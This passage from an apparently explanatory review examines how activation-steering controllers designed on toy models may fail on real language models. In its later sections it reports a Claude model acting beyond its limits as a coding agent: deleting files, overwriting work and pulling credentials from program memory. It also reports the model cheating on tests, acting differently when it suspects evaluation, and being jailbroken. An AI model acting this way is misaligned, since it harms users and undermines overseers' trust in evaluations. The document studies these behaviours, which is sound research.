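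But the choice of measurement is probably the main reason the results disagree. The reassuring results come mostly from tests of knowledge, reasoning and plain harmful requests, while the worst come from tests of social behaviour and jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé found both kinds of result in the same steered models, so the disagreement can't be only between careful and careless methods. An operator who reads that a steering method "preserves ability" may therefore learn little about whether it is safe to deploy, even if the claim is true.

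### Side effects and the one-variable controller

A toy model with one variable cannot represent side effects on ability or untargeted behaviour. In the drift example, the proportional controller settled at a drift of 1.25 with a push of -0.375, whereas an integral term would bring drift to zero with a push of -0.5. The integral controller is clearly better on the toy model, where drift is the only variable.

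Suppose that each unit of push away from drift also lowers the model's refusal score by 0.8 points. The proportional controller then lowers the score by 0.3 points and the integral controller by 0.4, for as long as each keeps pushing. The toy model contains no number for deciding whether removing the last 1.25 units of drift is worth losing another 0.1 points of refusal, so testing the controllers on it would always favour the harder push.

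A designer could add refusal as a second output, measure its coefficient in the network, and penalise changes in refusal. Covering all the behaviours in Ong and colleagues' matrix would require dozens of such coefficients for each vector, measured again for each new model. The designer would also need coefficients measured on hostile prompts, because Goyal and Daumé's vectors would have looked almost harmless if tested only on plain requests.

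## Activations outside their normal range, and models that resist steering

A designer who measured all those coefficients would still usually assume that the state space is flat and the system is passive. In a flat space, every combination of values is a possible state, and a push of a given size means the same thing everywhere. A passive system follows its rule whether or not a controller is present and never counteracts the push. The drift equation relies on both assumptions, and experiments on real networks give reasons to doubt each.

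### Straight pushes and curved regions

The activations that a network computes on ordinary inputs fill only part of the available space. Suppose they lie on a circle of radius 1, with one behaviour at (1, 0) and another a quarter of the way round at (0, 1). The difference between the two points is (-1, 1), and steering by adding half of it to the first point gives (0.5, 0.5). That point is only about 0.71 from the centre, so no ordinary input would produce it. The point halfway along the arc is about (0.71, 0.71).

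Feedback does not correct this error. The reading along the steering vector, v·h, is zero at both (0.5, 0.5) and (0.71, 0.71), so a controller with a set point of zero would not distinguish between them. Smaller pushes don't help either, because ten small pushes along v end in the same place as one push ten times as large. To stay on the circle, the controller would have to change direction as it went.

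The error shrinks quickly as the two points get closer. Halfway between opposite points the radius is zero, but halfway between points 10 degrees apart it is 0.996. A flat model may therefore be adequate for gentle steering. *PersonaManifold* (2026), which concerns the personas a language model can adopt, reports that the straight path between some pairs of personas crosses regions that contain no observed personas, where the model becomes incoherent. For other pairs, the straight path nearly coincides with the curved one. The paper uses the ratio of the curved path's length to the straight path's length as a warning sign. On the circle, this ratio is 1.11 for points 90 degrees apart and 1.57 for opposite points.

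A controller can also push activations too far out. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines the effect of replacing one coordinate of an activation and leaving the others alone. Suppose that natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Setting the first coordinate of (0, 1) to 1 gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Each value is normal by itself, but the two never occur together. Grant and colleagues prove that enough replacements of this kind will move activations out of almost any region, unless it is a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes. Activation capping and the JSON controller also set one reading and leave the rest of the vector alone, so they run the same risk.

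### Pathways that are inactive on normal inputs

Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention, including adding a difference of means, all moved activations away from their natural distribution. They call the altered activations divergent representations.

Divergence is harmless for many purposes if it doesn't affect later layers. For example, if later layers respond only to whether a number is positive, changing that number from 2 to 5 doesn't affect the output. Divergence is "pernicious" when it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave inactive, or when it changes behaviour only in contexts nobody has tested.

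They demonstrate an inactive pathway in a network small enough to check by hand. It has three units, each of which outputs zero unless its total input is positive, and it answers A if the outputs add up to more than zero. Ordinary A inputs turn on the first or second unit. Ordinary B inputs turn on none of them, and no ordinary input of either class turns on the third, whose total input is

h1 + h2 - h3 - h4

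One of the B activations is (0, 0, 1, 0), which gives the third unit a total of -1. The average difference between A and B activations is (0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5). Adding this difference to the B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5), which raises the total to 0.5 and turns the third unit on. The network now answers A, as intended, but only because of a unit that plays no part in ordinary A answers. For the other B activation, adding the same difference produces an A answer through the first unit, which ordinary A inputs do use. The output alone doesn't distinguish these two cases.

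This is also a problem for reduced models. At (0, 0, 1, 0), all three units are off, and a very small change leaves them off. A linear approximation at that point would predict that the push has no effect on the score, but the push raises the score from 0 to 0.5. Measuring the network's local response therefore doesn't reveal a pathway that becomes active only further away.

Grant and colleagues then add a third possible answer, C, which depends partly on a number supplied by the context. Without the push, the network switches from B to C only when this number exceeds 1.25. After the push, the network outputs A if the number is below 0.75 and C if it is above. An operator who tested the push only in contexts with values up to 0.7 would see it work every time, but a user whose context had a value of 0.9 would get C. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change, and note that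 ruling it out would require testing every possible context.

The steering vectors that seemed safe until someone tried a jailbreak fit this description, although nobody has shown that inactive pathways caused those failures. Grant and colleagues measured divergence in real networks, but they constructed their examples of inactive pathways and dormant changes. Such effects are clearly possible, but how often they occur in a deployed model is unknown.

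Grant and colleagues tested a partial remedy, which penalises altered activations that are far from natural ones with the intended properties. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced this divergence without making the intervention less accurate. In a small artificial network, interventions with less divergence also worked better on classes left out of training. But they caution that an intervention can still turn on an inactive pathway even when divergence is reduced.

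### Steering along the curve

If natural activations lie on a curve, an operator could steer along it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The researchers averaged the layer-28 activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The curve was a closed loop for weekdays and months, but had two ends for letters of the alphabet and people's ages.

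They then moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. On the straight path, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and around the middle an unrelated word was sometimes more likely than any day. A controller designed on a flat model relies on half the push producing half the change, but the halfway point on the straight path may not correspond to any sensible answer.

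Wurgaft and colleagues scored each path by how far its outputs strayed from those the model produces without steering, so lower scores mean more natural outputs. The curved paths scored about 2.8 times better on average. The researchers also started from a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths followed the curve more closely than a straight line did.

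This evidence isn't fully independent, because the curve passes through the average activation for every intermediate answer. It is therefore unsurprising that the model gives natural answers at those points. To construct the curve, the researchers also had to know all the possible answers and their order.

*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) repeated the four tasks on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. It compared a straight line and a curve through the averages with a path computed from a learned measure of how different the model's outputs are. That measure doesn't require labeled prompts or a specified order of answers. The two papers score on different scales, so the scores in the table can be compared only within each paper.

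| Task | Wurgaft: straight | Wurgaft: curve | Oozeer: straight | Oozeer: curve | Oozeer: learned path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 |

In the second set of runs, the curve through the averages had almost no advantage over the straight line. The learned path was much more natural for weekdays and months, but less natural for letters and ages. This is partly because the other two methods often failed to steer, and, as Oozeer and colleagues point out, a method that hardly moves the model scores well for staying close to where it started. On weekdays, the other two methods gave the target day a probability of only 5 per cent at the end of the path, compared with 20 per cent for the learned path.

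The three methods differ in how much of the activation vector they replace, as well as in the shape of the path. The learned method replaces all 4,096 numbers, while the other two replace only a 64-dimensional part. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge this difference and suggest giving all three methods the full vector in future work. Until someone does, it is hard to know how much of the learned method's success comes from following a better path.

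*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of steering in a straight line changing something the operator wanted to leave alone. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B a list of numbers drawn at random from a bell curve with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number had roughly the same mean and spread. The researchers then steered the activations halfway towards those for a list with a mean of 700. This raised the mean of the predictions as intended, but also made them much more spread out. Steering along the curve of natural activations moved the mean while largely preserving the spread.

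An even mixture of the two original bell curves would have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 224. The steered predictions may not have matched this mixture exactly, but the example shows why a sensor that measured only the mean would miss the problem.

The same model also changed its predictions in a way that one drift variable can't represent. When the mean of the numbers in the list switched from 300 to 700, without any steering, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the predicted spread widened and took about 300 numbers to return to normal. A toy model of the mean alone would show the model settling long before it did.

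Control with only a few variables is possible despite curvature. In the circle example, a controller could work well by measuring and changing one coordinate, the angle. In another experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues had Llama learn an arbitrary five-by-five grid of words from examples in the prompt. Steering along one coordinate of the fitted surface moved the predictions across the grid and barely changed their vertical position. A toy model's drift variable could in principle be such a coordinate, but someone would first have to find the surface in the network's own activations.

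Nobody has established such a coordinate for the behaviours an operator would most want to control. Weekdays have an agreed order and each answer is a single word, whereas a sycophantic reply can run to several paragraphs. Wurgaft and colleagues describe their settings as simple and leave refusal, sycophancy and persuasion to future work. They also tested a small video model that predicts a car's position in a valley, but that task also has an obvious physical coordinate. Sarfati and colleagues limit their conclusions to numerical settings.

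Restoring each activation to its original length doesn't fully solve the problem either. Angular Steering preserves length by rotating activations, and *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) gives some support for rotation. Across seven language models, the direction of an activation carried most of the information about a concept, while its length carried almost none. But at high steering strengths, a modest increase in length reduced perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8 without much change in the steering effect. The region that activations normally occupy is evidently more complicated than a circle, and a designer can't assume that keeping their length constant will keep the text fluent.

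### Layers that may undo a push

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that natural activations lie in separate basins, regions where later layers pull a disturbed activation back towards its usual place. On this account, steering works only when it moves an activation into another basin. Fernando and Guitchounts saw activations recover after displacing them in the middle of Llama, which would fit this idea.

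If it is right, the response to a push has a threshold. Suppose the boundary is 2 units away. A push of 1 has almost no lasting effect, while a push of 2.1 changes the behaviour completely. A designer who judged the controller's effect from the smaller push would conclude that the behaviour could not be steered. A proportional controller might do nothing useful until a slight increase in the error took the activation across the boundary.

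Ong and colleagues found that most side effects grew in proportion to steering strength, which seems to contradict this. But they averaged over 96 prompts. If each prompt had its own threshold, more prompts would cross theirs as the strength increased, and the average could rise smoothly even though each response changed suddenly. An operator who controls one conversation at a time would need to know whether individual responses change gradually or suddenly.

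### A model that returns to the topic

Language models can also react to steering after it has changed the text. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues asked models 38 questions that called for an explanation, on subjects such as mathematics and housekeeping, while steering them towards something irrelevant. Their steering vectors were features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many components, some of which people can interpret. One feature represented culinary terms. They applied the steering at every generated token.

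They set the steering strength separately for each feature so that the models' first attempts at an answer scored an average of 30 out of 100 for relevance, compared with around 90 without steering. Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, used phrases such as "wait, that's not right" to identify where each new attempt began, and scored each attempt.

In one case, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate a probability while steering it towards body positions. It started with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant explanation. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. The second still included a stray reference to Snell's law, a rule about how light bends. McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to the steering, which was still active.

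Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 steered responses. In about half of these, the last attempt was better than the first, so the rate of successful recovery was 3.8 per cent. The four smaller models, from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, each recovered in less than 1 per cent of responses. In a test without steering, none of the 7,892 responses contained a restart, so the larger model's restarts were not simply a habit. Steering vectors derived from Wikipedia text produced a recovery rate of 3.6 per cent, so the effect does not depend on the autoencoder.

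McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features involved in the recovery. They paired questions with either matching answers or answers to other questions, and found 26 features whose activity differed between the two. Setting these features to zero during steering reduced the share of responses with repeated attempts from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent, and the rate of successful recovery from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent. First attempts scored about the same as before, so the change apparently affected recovery and not the quality of the initial answer.

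Turning off random features with similar activity did not reduce recovery, and the effect of the 26 features also appeared on 20 new questions. This is good evidence that the features contribute to self-correction. But most of the restarts still happened with the 26 features turned off, and McKenzie and colleagues don't claim to have found a dedicated monitoring mechanism. About half of the features were more active on irrelevant text, and the rest on relevant text.

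Irrelevant text in its own response is enough to make the model start again, even if it doesn't detect the steering itself. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of the model the irrelevant opening of a steered response, the copy corrected itself in 7.0 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the steered model in a matched comparison. Continued steering also makes recovery harder, since about 95 per cent of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, against about 50 per cent under steering.

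It is less clear how the model stays on the topic afterwards. McKenzie and colleagues used 447 recoveries to measure how the relevance of the steered model's text depended on the text before it. The average score was 8.7 with no preceding text, 30.4 after a relevant passage as long as the correction, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Relevant preceding text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the correction's particular wording, or from something inside the network that opposes the steering.

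McKenzie and colleagues suggest that this resistance might limit the damage if an attacker gained access to the activations and steered the model towards harmful content. It could also obstruct an operator's safety controller, which uses the same kind of push, because the model cannot distinguish a beneficial push from a hostile one. Instructing the model to stop and return to the topic after noticing a digression raised the rate of repeated attempts from 7.4 to 31.7 per cent. A developer who added such an instruction as a defence could make the operator's own steering less reliable.

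The experiment does not show how often a model would resist useful steering. A paragraph about cooking in an answer about closets is an obvious mistake, but an answer that steering has made slightly less flattering may contain nothing for the model to correct. McKenzie and colleagues did not test steering aimed at honesty or harmful content. They also counted only explicit restarts, so the model and the smaller ones may have recovered in other cases without saying so.

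A passive toy model would describe even the observed resistance badly, because recovery happens suddenly and in only a few responses. Suppose a constant push raises a behaviour's score to 5 in 96 of 100 conversations, but the AI model returns to a score of 1 in the other four. The average score is 4.84. A designer who fitted a drift equation to this average would conclude that the push was about 3 per cent too weak and increase it in every conversation, although it was already correct in 96 of them. A model with separate regimes, like the one Carson and Reisizadeh fitted to reasoning, would be a better starting point, but it would need a rule for how the text and the push affect the chance of a switch between regimes.

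A feedback controller could also make the output worse if it treats recovery, the model's return to the topic, as an error to correct. McKenzie and colleagues found that recovery was most common at intermediate steering strengths. With stronger steering, the text became repetitive and the model recovered less often. A controller that raised the strength until the model stopped recovering could therefore reach its target by making the model incoherent.

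## Evidence from long conversations, other languages and production-scale models

The experiments described so far mostly measured single replies to English prompts, from open models that researchers could alter. Some evidence now comes from longer conversations, other languages and more capable models whose weights only the developer has.

### Twenty turns with the same push

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, towards one of five subjects, such as islands or the regulation of medicines, in 20-turn conversations. They ran 30 conversations with each method and chose each method's settings on the first reply. The later user messages came from a fixed list of follow-up questions that could suit any subject but relied on the earlier conversation. A larger Qwen model scored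 every reply from 0 to 2 on how far the subject was present and, separately, on fluency. A reply counted as a success if it scored at least 1 on both.

The table gives the percentage of replies that passed, averaged separately over the first three turns and the last three. Linear-AcT, the best of the earlier steering methods, fits a map that moves activations from their usual distribution to the one typical of the subject. The system prompt was an instruction to work the subject into every response.

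| Method | On the subject | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added vector (difference of means) | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| Linear-AcT | 66 → 59 | 83 → 76 | 52 → 37 |
| Contrastive Covariance Steering | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |
| System prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |

With the system prompt, the model stayed fluent but mentioned the subject less and less. With the added vector, it kept mentioning the subject about as often, but its text deteriorated into repetition. A controller that measured only how often the model mentioned the subject would have read 51 per cent at the start and 50 per cent at the end, so it would not have changed the vector's strength even as the number of fluent replies fell by four fifths.

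Contrastive Covariance Steering, Xenos and colleagues' own method, also adds a fixed vector but filters it first. They compare the target concept's average activation with the average over many other concepts, then discard directions along which examples of the other concepts vary more than examples of the target. In a separate test, they drew about 90 per cent of the examples from one group of topics so that the topic would leak into the vector. This cut the unfiltered vector's score by 46 per cent and the filtered vector's by 12 per cent. The breakdown over long conversations therefore probably comes partly from impurities in the vector, and a cleaner vector can keep working for 20 turns even in open loop.

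The filtered vector's lead over the system prompt at the end, 80 per cent against 71, could be chance with only 30 conversations. The fluency scores also need some caution, since people's ratings of a sample of single replies agreed only weakly with the language model's (a rank correlation of 0.19), largely because the language model was stricter. But a fall from 65 to 13 per cent is too large for strictness to explain, especially when the pass mark was only 1 out of 2. More importantly, every target was a subject to mention, so the test didn't measure how long a push away from flattery or towards honesty would last.

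### How the cache carries a push forward

Xenos and colleagues link the decline to the key-value cache. They add the vector at layer 21 to each generated token, which also changes the keys and values cached in the layers above. Each new token is therefore steered both directly and through the cached entries of earlier tokens. With replies of up to 300 tokens, the cache may hold entries from 6,000 steered tokens by the end of the conversation.

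If each turn adds 1 unit of push and carries over 40 per cent of the previous turn's total, the total goes from 1 to 1.4, 1.56 and 1.62, and levels off at 1.67. An operator who had set the strength to the maximum usable on the first reply would be about two thirds above that limit a few turns later. The 40 per cent is invented, but Xenos and colleagues did choose their strengths using the first reply, so such a build-up would have shown up as the loss of fluency they saw.

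The damage can also persist through the text. A model that has its own repetitive replies in its context tends to produce more repetition, with or without steering. To separate the effect of the text from that of the cache, a researcher could discard the cache after each turn, rebuild it from the text with the steering off, and see whether the next steered reply improved. The comparison did not include this test.

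If the cache is the main cause, a controller should push less as the conversation grows, and Xenos and colleagues suggest that fixed steering may need a decaying schedule beyond 20 turns. If the text is the main cause, a weaker push would leave the bad replies in place, much as Farid's controllers did with GPT-2.

If someone measured how much of a push carries over from one turn to the next, a simple equation based on the drift rule could be used to schedule the pushes. The resting levels that Dongre and colleagues fitted to conversations would not work for this, because their models ran without steering, so their caches held no earlier pushes.

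### An English threshold in thirty other languages

Lu and colleagues used English text to calibrate both the Assistant Axis and the floor below which activation capping raises a reading. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) recomputed the axis in 31 languages for Qwen3-32B, one of the models on which Lu and colleagues had tested capping. They used another language model to translate 30 roles and 50 questions, then computed each language's axis from the replies in that language.

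Two independent English runs produced axes with a cosine similarity of 0.969. Similarity between English and the other languages averaged 0.743 and ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886, so chance differences between samples of replies explain little of Swahili's low similarity to English. Similarity to English was generally lower for languages with less text on the web, averaging 0.846 for the group with the most text and 0.577 for the group with the least. No person checked the translations, and errors are probably most common in the languages with the least text, so they may account for part of this pattern.

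Yoo and colleagues averaged the model's activations in each language when it answered without playing a role, then projected each average onto the English axis at layers 46 to 53, where Lu and colleagues had applied the cap. Only the English average lay above the floor. The other 30 languages' averages lay below it, and tended to be further below for languages with less text.

Suppose the floor is 10, and typical replies measure 11 in English and 7 in another language. The cap then leaves a typical English reply unchanged but raises a typical reply in the other language by 3, although nothing is wrong with it. In control terms, the operator has moved the controller to a system with a different normal level without changing the set point.

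All 30 languages fell below the floor, but by Lu and colleagues' account the floor lies near the average English Assistant response, so a small shift is enough to put a language under it. The widening gap is better evidence of a real problem. However, it shows only where ordinary replies lie, not how capping would change behaviour in those languages. Capping might even help there, since models are often less safe in languages with little training text, and the cap would push those languages hardest. But an operator could not rely on Lu and colleagues' English ability tests, because the pushes would be larger and much more frequent than in English.

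The direction carried over to other languages better than the floor did. Yoo and colleagues gave the model 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages, together with a jailbreak that told it to play a harmful character. The model gave clear and useful help in 51.1 per cent of cases without steering, and in 22.9 per cent when steered strongly towards the Assistant end. Each language's own axis had only a small advantage over the English one. Steering away from the Assistant along the language's own axis produced on average 2.1 percentage points more harmful help than steering along the English axis. Steering towards the Assistant along the language's own axis reduced harmful help more than the English axis did at every strength, but the difference was significant at only one strength, where it was 1.8 points.

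An operator might therefore be able to keep the English direction and recalibrate only the floor. But the floor would have to change with the language when a user switches or mixes languages in a conversation. An attacker could also look for a language in which the operator had set the floor badly.

### Emotion vectors and destructive actions in a Claude model

Outside researchers cannot normally steer the most capable commercial models, so the evidence about these models comes from their developers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, describes several steering experiments on earlier versions of the model, some of which behaved worse than the final one. Anthropic offered the model only to selected partners, for defensive security work.

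One group of experiments concerned destructive actions the model sometimes took as a coding agent, such as deleting files that the user hadn't asked it to delete, overwriting another developer's work, or changing a live database in response to a diagnostic question. Anthropic took transcripts of such incidents from internal use, cut each one off just before the destructive action, and had the model continue from there many times. It then repeated this while adding vectors for emotions and character traits. Each emotion vector came from the model's activations on stories whose characters felt that emotion.

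Steering towards peaceful or relaxed states made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Steering towards frustration, paranoia, or a perfectionist, cautious or analytical character had the opposite effects. Without steering, readings for positive emotions were also higher, on average, before destructive actions than before the model stopped to think in otherwise similar transcripts. This agreement makes it less likely that the steering result comes only from unnatural activations.

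A toy model with a single axis from bad states to good ones would predict the reverse. Its designer would put calm at the good end and frustration at the bad end, assume that misconduct becomes rarer towards the good end, and build a controller to make the AI model calmer. Sharma's Gubernaut has a similar aim in conversation.

Anthropic's tentative explanation is that positive emotion pushes the model to act at once, whereas negative emotion makes it stop and deliberate, and it then usually notices the risk. If a push towards calm lowers the chance of deliberation by 20 percentage points, and deliberation lowers the chance of a destructive action by 50 points, the push raises the chance of a destructive action by 10 points. A toy model with only a good-to-bad axis has no variable for deliberation, so it cannot represent the step through which calm increases the risk.

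Feedback can compensate for a moderate error in the size of a coefficient, but if the sign is wrong, the correction makes the problem worse. Suppose that destructive actions occur in 4 per cent of sessions, and that the designer believes each unit of calm lowers this rate by 0.1 percentage points. The controller applies five units of calm for every percentage point of destructive actions. If the designer is right, the rate settles at about 2.7 per cent. If each unit of calm instead raises the rate by 0.1 points, the rate settles at 8 per cent, and with ten units per percentage point instead of five, it would keep rising until something else stopped it.

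Reversing the sign would not give a safe rule either. Anthropic also reports that repeated failure at a task made representations of desperation more active, and that this activity fell again when the model cheated on the test. This suggests that a controller that kept an agent frustrated to protect users' files might make it more willing to cheat, although it does not prove that desperation causes cheating.

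Keeping Claude frustrated or paranoid in every session could also be a serious wrong if Claude has experiences that matter morally, and Anthropic says it is deeply uncertain whether Claude does. The vectors for caution and analysis protected equally well without this drawback, so an operator would do better to start with them.

All the transcripts came from sessions in which the model had been about to do something destructive. The experiment therefore shows how emotion vectors affect the model at such moments, but not during ordinary coding.

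### A push that reverses its effect

Even a controller with the right sign can fail if that sign is correct over only part of the range. In another transcript, a user asked Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model had no signing credentials. When it said so, the user objected that it had done this before. The model then searched the file system for credentials and finally tried to extract them from a running program's memory.

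Anthropic steered the model on this transcript using a sparse autoencoder feature that represents unsafe and risky code. Reducing the feature made the model less likely to search for credentials, because it used ordinary means to do the task. Increasing the feature also made the search less likely, because the model more often recognised the task as unsafe and refused. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the misconduct more common, and refusals outweighed this effect only at higher strengths.

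Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the unsafe action and a negative judgement of it. A small increase may make the model think of the action, while a large one triggers the judgement. Whatever the mechanism, a proportional controller relies on a larger push having more of the same effect, and here it did not. The reversal came well before the text degraded, so a limit on perplexity would not have prevented it. A low reading is also ambiguous, since the model might not be considering anything unsafe or might have failed to notice that something was unsafe.

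Anthropic compared the model at different stages of training and found that the causal effects of individual features often changed. A controller's coefficients could therefore be wrong for the next version of the model, even if the features still appeared to represent the same things.

### Steering to check a safety test

Anthropic also used steering to check whether the model behaved well only because it suspected a test. The company had used the same general method on earlier models, including Claude Opus 4.6. It made vectors from pairs of prompts that differed in whether an agent recognised a test, whether someone was monitoring its output, or whether it behaved differently when observed. It then subtracted these vectors at every layer during simulated conversations designed to bring out misconduct, using about the highest strength that did not obviously damage the text.

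Subtracting the vectors made the model mention being tested less often and moderately increased its misconduct. The largest change was in its willingness to help people with harmful requests. Deception rose only slightly, and no steered transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The model's overall rate of misconduct remained below the rates for unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic describes the results as consistent with those for previous models.

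Vectors from unrelated sentence pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving, had smaller effects or none that were statistically significant, so the change did not come from disturbing the activations in just any direction. But it may not have come from removing the model's suspicion, because the vectors for test awareness might also have side effects on refusal, like the trait vectors that Li and colleagues tested. Vectors for other safety-related traits would be a more convincing control.

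The experiment also bears on whether controls will face similar activations before and after release. In the simulated conversations that Anthropic examined, 7.6 per cent of the model's turns showed signs that it was aware of being tested, usually only in its activations. In transcripts of internal coding work, the share was about 0.3 per cent. A designer who set a threshold using test conversations might therefore find a different distribution of readings after release. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the later models Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the two models' behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

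### Steering a model spread over several processors

Unlike a toy model, a large model can be too big for one graphics processor. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes, more than many processors can hold. Operators therefore use tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's calculations among several processors that exchange partial results before the next layer begins.

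The steering software has to account for how the model is split across processors. Suppose four processors each calculate part of a layer's output and then add their parts together. If each adds the full vector αv before the sum, the model receives a push of 4αv. If each processor instead holds only a quarter of the activation vector, it can add its own quarter of αv, but it can't calculate the reading v·h alone. A closed-loop controller then has to combine four partial readings before it can set the size of the push.

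*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) describes software that reads and steers activations in this arrangement, using four processors with 48 gigabytes of memory each. The tests covered models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 70B produced about 20 tokens a second while the software recorded activations at every layer. Recording the output of all 80 layers takes about 2 gigabytes for a text of 1,500 tokens, or 6 gigabytes if the software also keeps the outputs of attention and the multilayer perceptrons. A researcher computing a reduced model can manage that much storage, but it would be harder for a company with thousands of simultaneous users. A simple controller could avoid most of the storage because it uses only the current reading.

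To test steering, Desai and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about corrigibility, self-awareness and power-seeking, and measured how the model's tendency to choose the target answer changed with steering strength. At layer 35 of Llama 3.1 70B, the tendency rose fairly steadily, by about 0.7 per unit of strength. Steering earlier layers had much less effect. Beyond a strength of about 1.5, the effect levelled off and the text sometimes became less fluent.

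The paper offers little support for the claim that steering causes no loss of speed. The software was up to 41 times as fast as an older tool, but that comparison concerns reading activations on a smaller model, and it does not compare the same system with steering on and off. The paper also has several signs of an unfinished draft. One table's caption still contains a reminder to replace dummy values, and the time for 1,500 tokens on the 70B model is 75 seconds in the text but 61.3 seconds in a table. Another table gives steering results for layers 35 and 62 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has only 32 layers.

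The claim is still plausible on simple arithmetic. Each activation vector in the 70B model has 8,192 numbers, so taking a reading and adding a push at all 80 layers requires about 2.6 million operations per token. That is about 0.002 per cent of the roughly 140 billion needed to run the model. Real delays are more likely to come from communication between processors, or from serving many users together when each needs a different push. Timing a steered service under load would settle the question in a way that single-letter answers to multiple-choice questions cannot.

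The 70B results at least suggest that a basic steering vector can still be applied when a model is split across processors. Lu et al. and McKenzie et al. also steered models of this size.

### Demonstrations and products

The best-known steered chatbot is probably Golden Gate Claude, which Anthropic opened to the public for a day in May 2024. Anthropic had amplified a feature that represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model brought up the bridge in conversations about almost anything. The demonstration showed that a company could serve a steered model to many users. But unlike a safety control, which should leave most conversations unchanged, it was meant to have conspicuous effects.

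Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released for general use in June 2026, is a less clear case. The original *System Card* described interventions that users would not see and that would limit the model's effectiveness when someone asked for help developing frontier language models. A company could produce such a limit with a steering vector, but also with added instructions or changed weights.

Anthropic soon changed the safeguard. The changelog in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 mentions the earlier version in an entry dated 11 June, two days after publication. Anthropic now describes a safeguard that passes the request to an Opus model. It also removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguards, and stated that certain concerns about Claude's welfare applied only to the earlier version. These edits suggest that the first safeguard changed the model's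 own processing in some way, because passing a request to another model would hardly raise either issue. A product may therefore have run with steered activations for a short time, though the edits do not establish this.

Apart from that uncertain case, no developer appears to have said publicly that it steers the activations of a product in regular service. This is weak evidence that none does, because companies do not disclose everything about how they run their models. But it means there are no published results from such a service against which to check a controller's predictions.

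The product safeguards that Anthropic describes in more detail act outside the model's activations. In Fable 5.2, for example, classifiers screen for high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology. Help Net Security reports that when they block one, Claude Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 answers instead. Much as in a steering controller, a measurement triggers an intervention, but here the intervention is to switch models, which cannot push Fable's activations into an unfamiliar region or leave altered results in its cache.

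Such a system still makes mistakes, and after a false alarm the user gets an answer from a different model. Anthropic recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocks in early testing of Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that the company temporarily chose a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it worked to reduce its classifiers' false positives. Designers of a steering controller that acts only on risky requests would have to make the same choice of margin, and they would also be less certain how each push changes the reply.

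## What evidence would show that a toy-model control transfers

To show that a controller designed on a toy model would work on a deployed model, someone has to change the deployed model's activations and compare the results with predictions written down beforehand. Records of the model's normal behavior can't show this, however long they are. Researchers have published methods for most of the necessary tests, but nobody appears to have run all of them on a controller designed on a toy model.

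### Why predicting undisturbed behaviour is not enough

Suppose that drift follows

D(next) = 0.9 D + 0.5 + b u

where u is the push and b, the input gain, is how much one unit of push changes drift. The original drift example assumed that b was 1. While nobody pushes, u is zero and b has no effect, so drift rises to 5 along the same path whatever b is. But with the controller u = -0.3 D, drift settles at 1.25 if b is 1, at 3.8 if b is 0.1 and at 12.5 if b is -0.2. A million conversations without steering could fit the 0.9 and the 0.5 perfectly and still not tell the designer which of these would happen.

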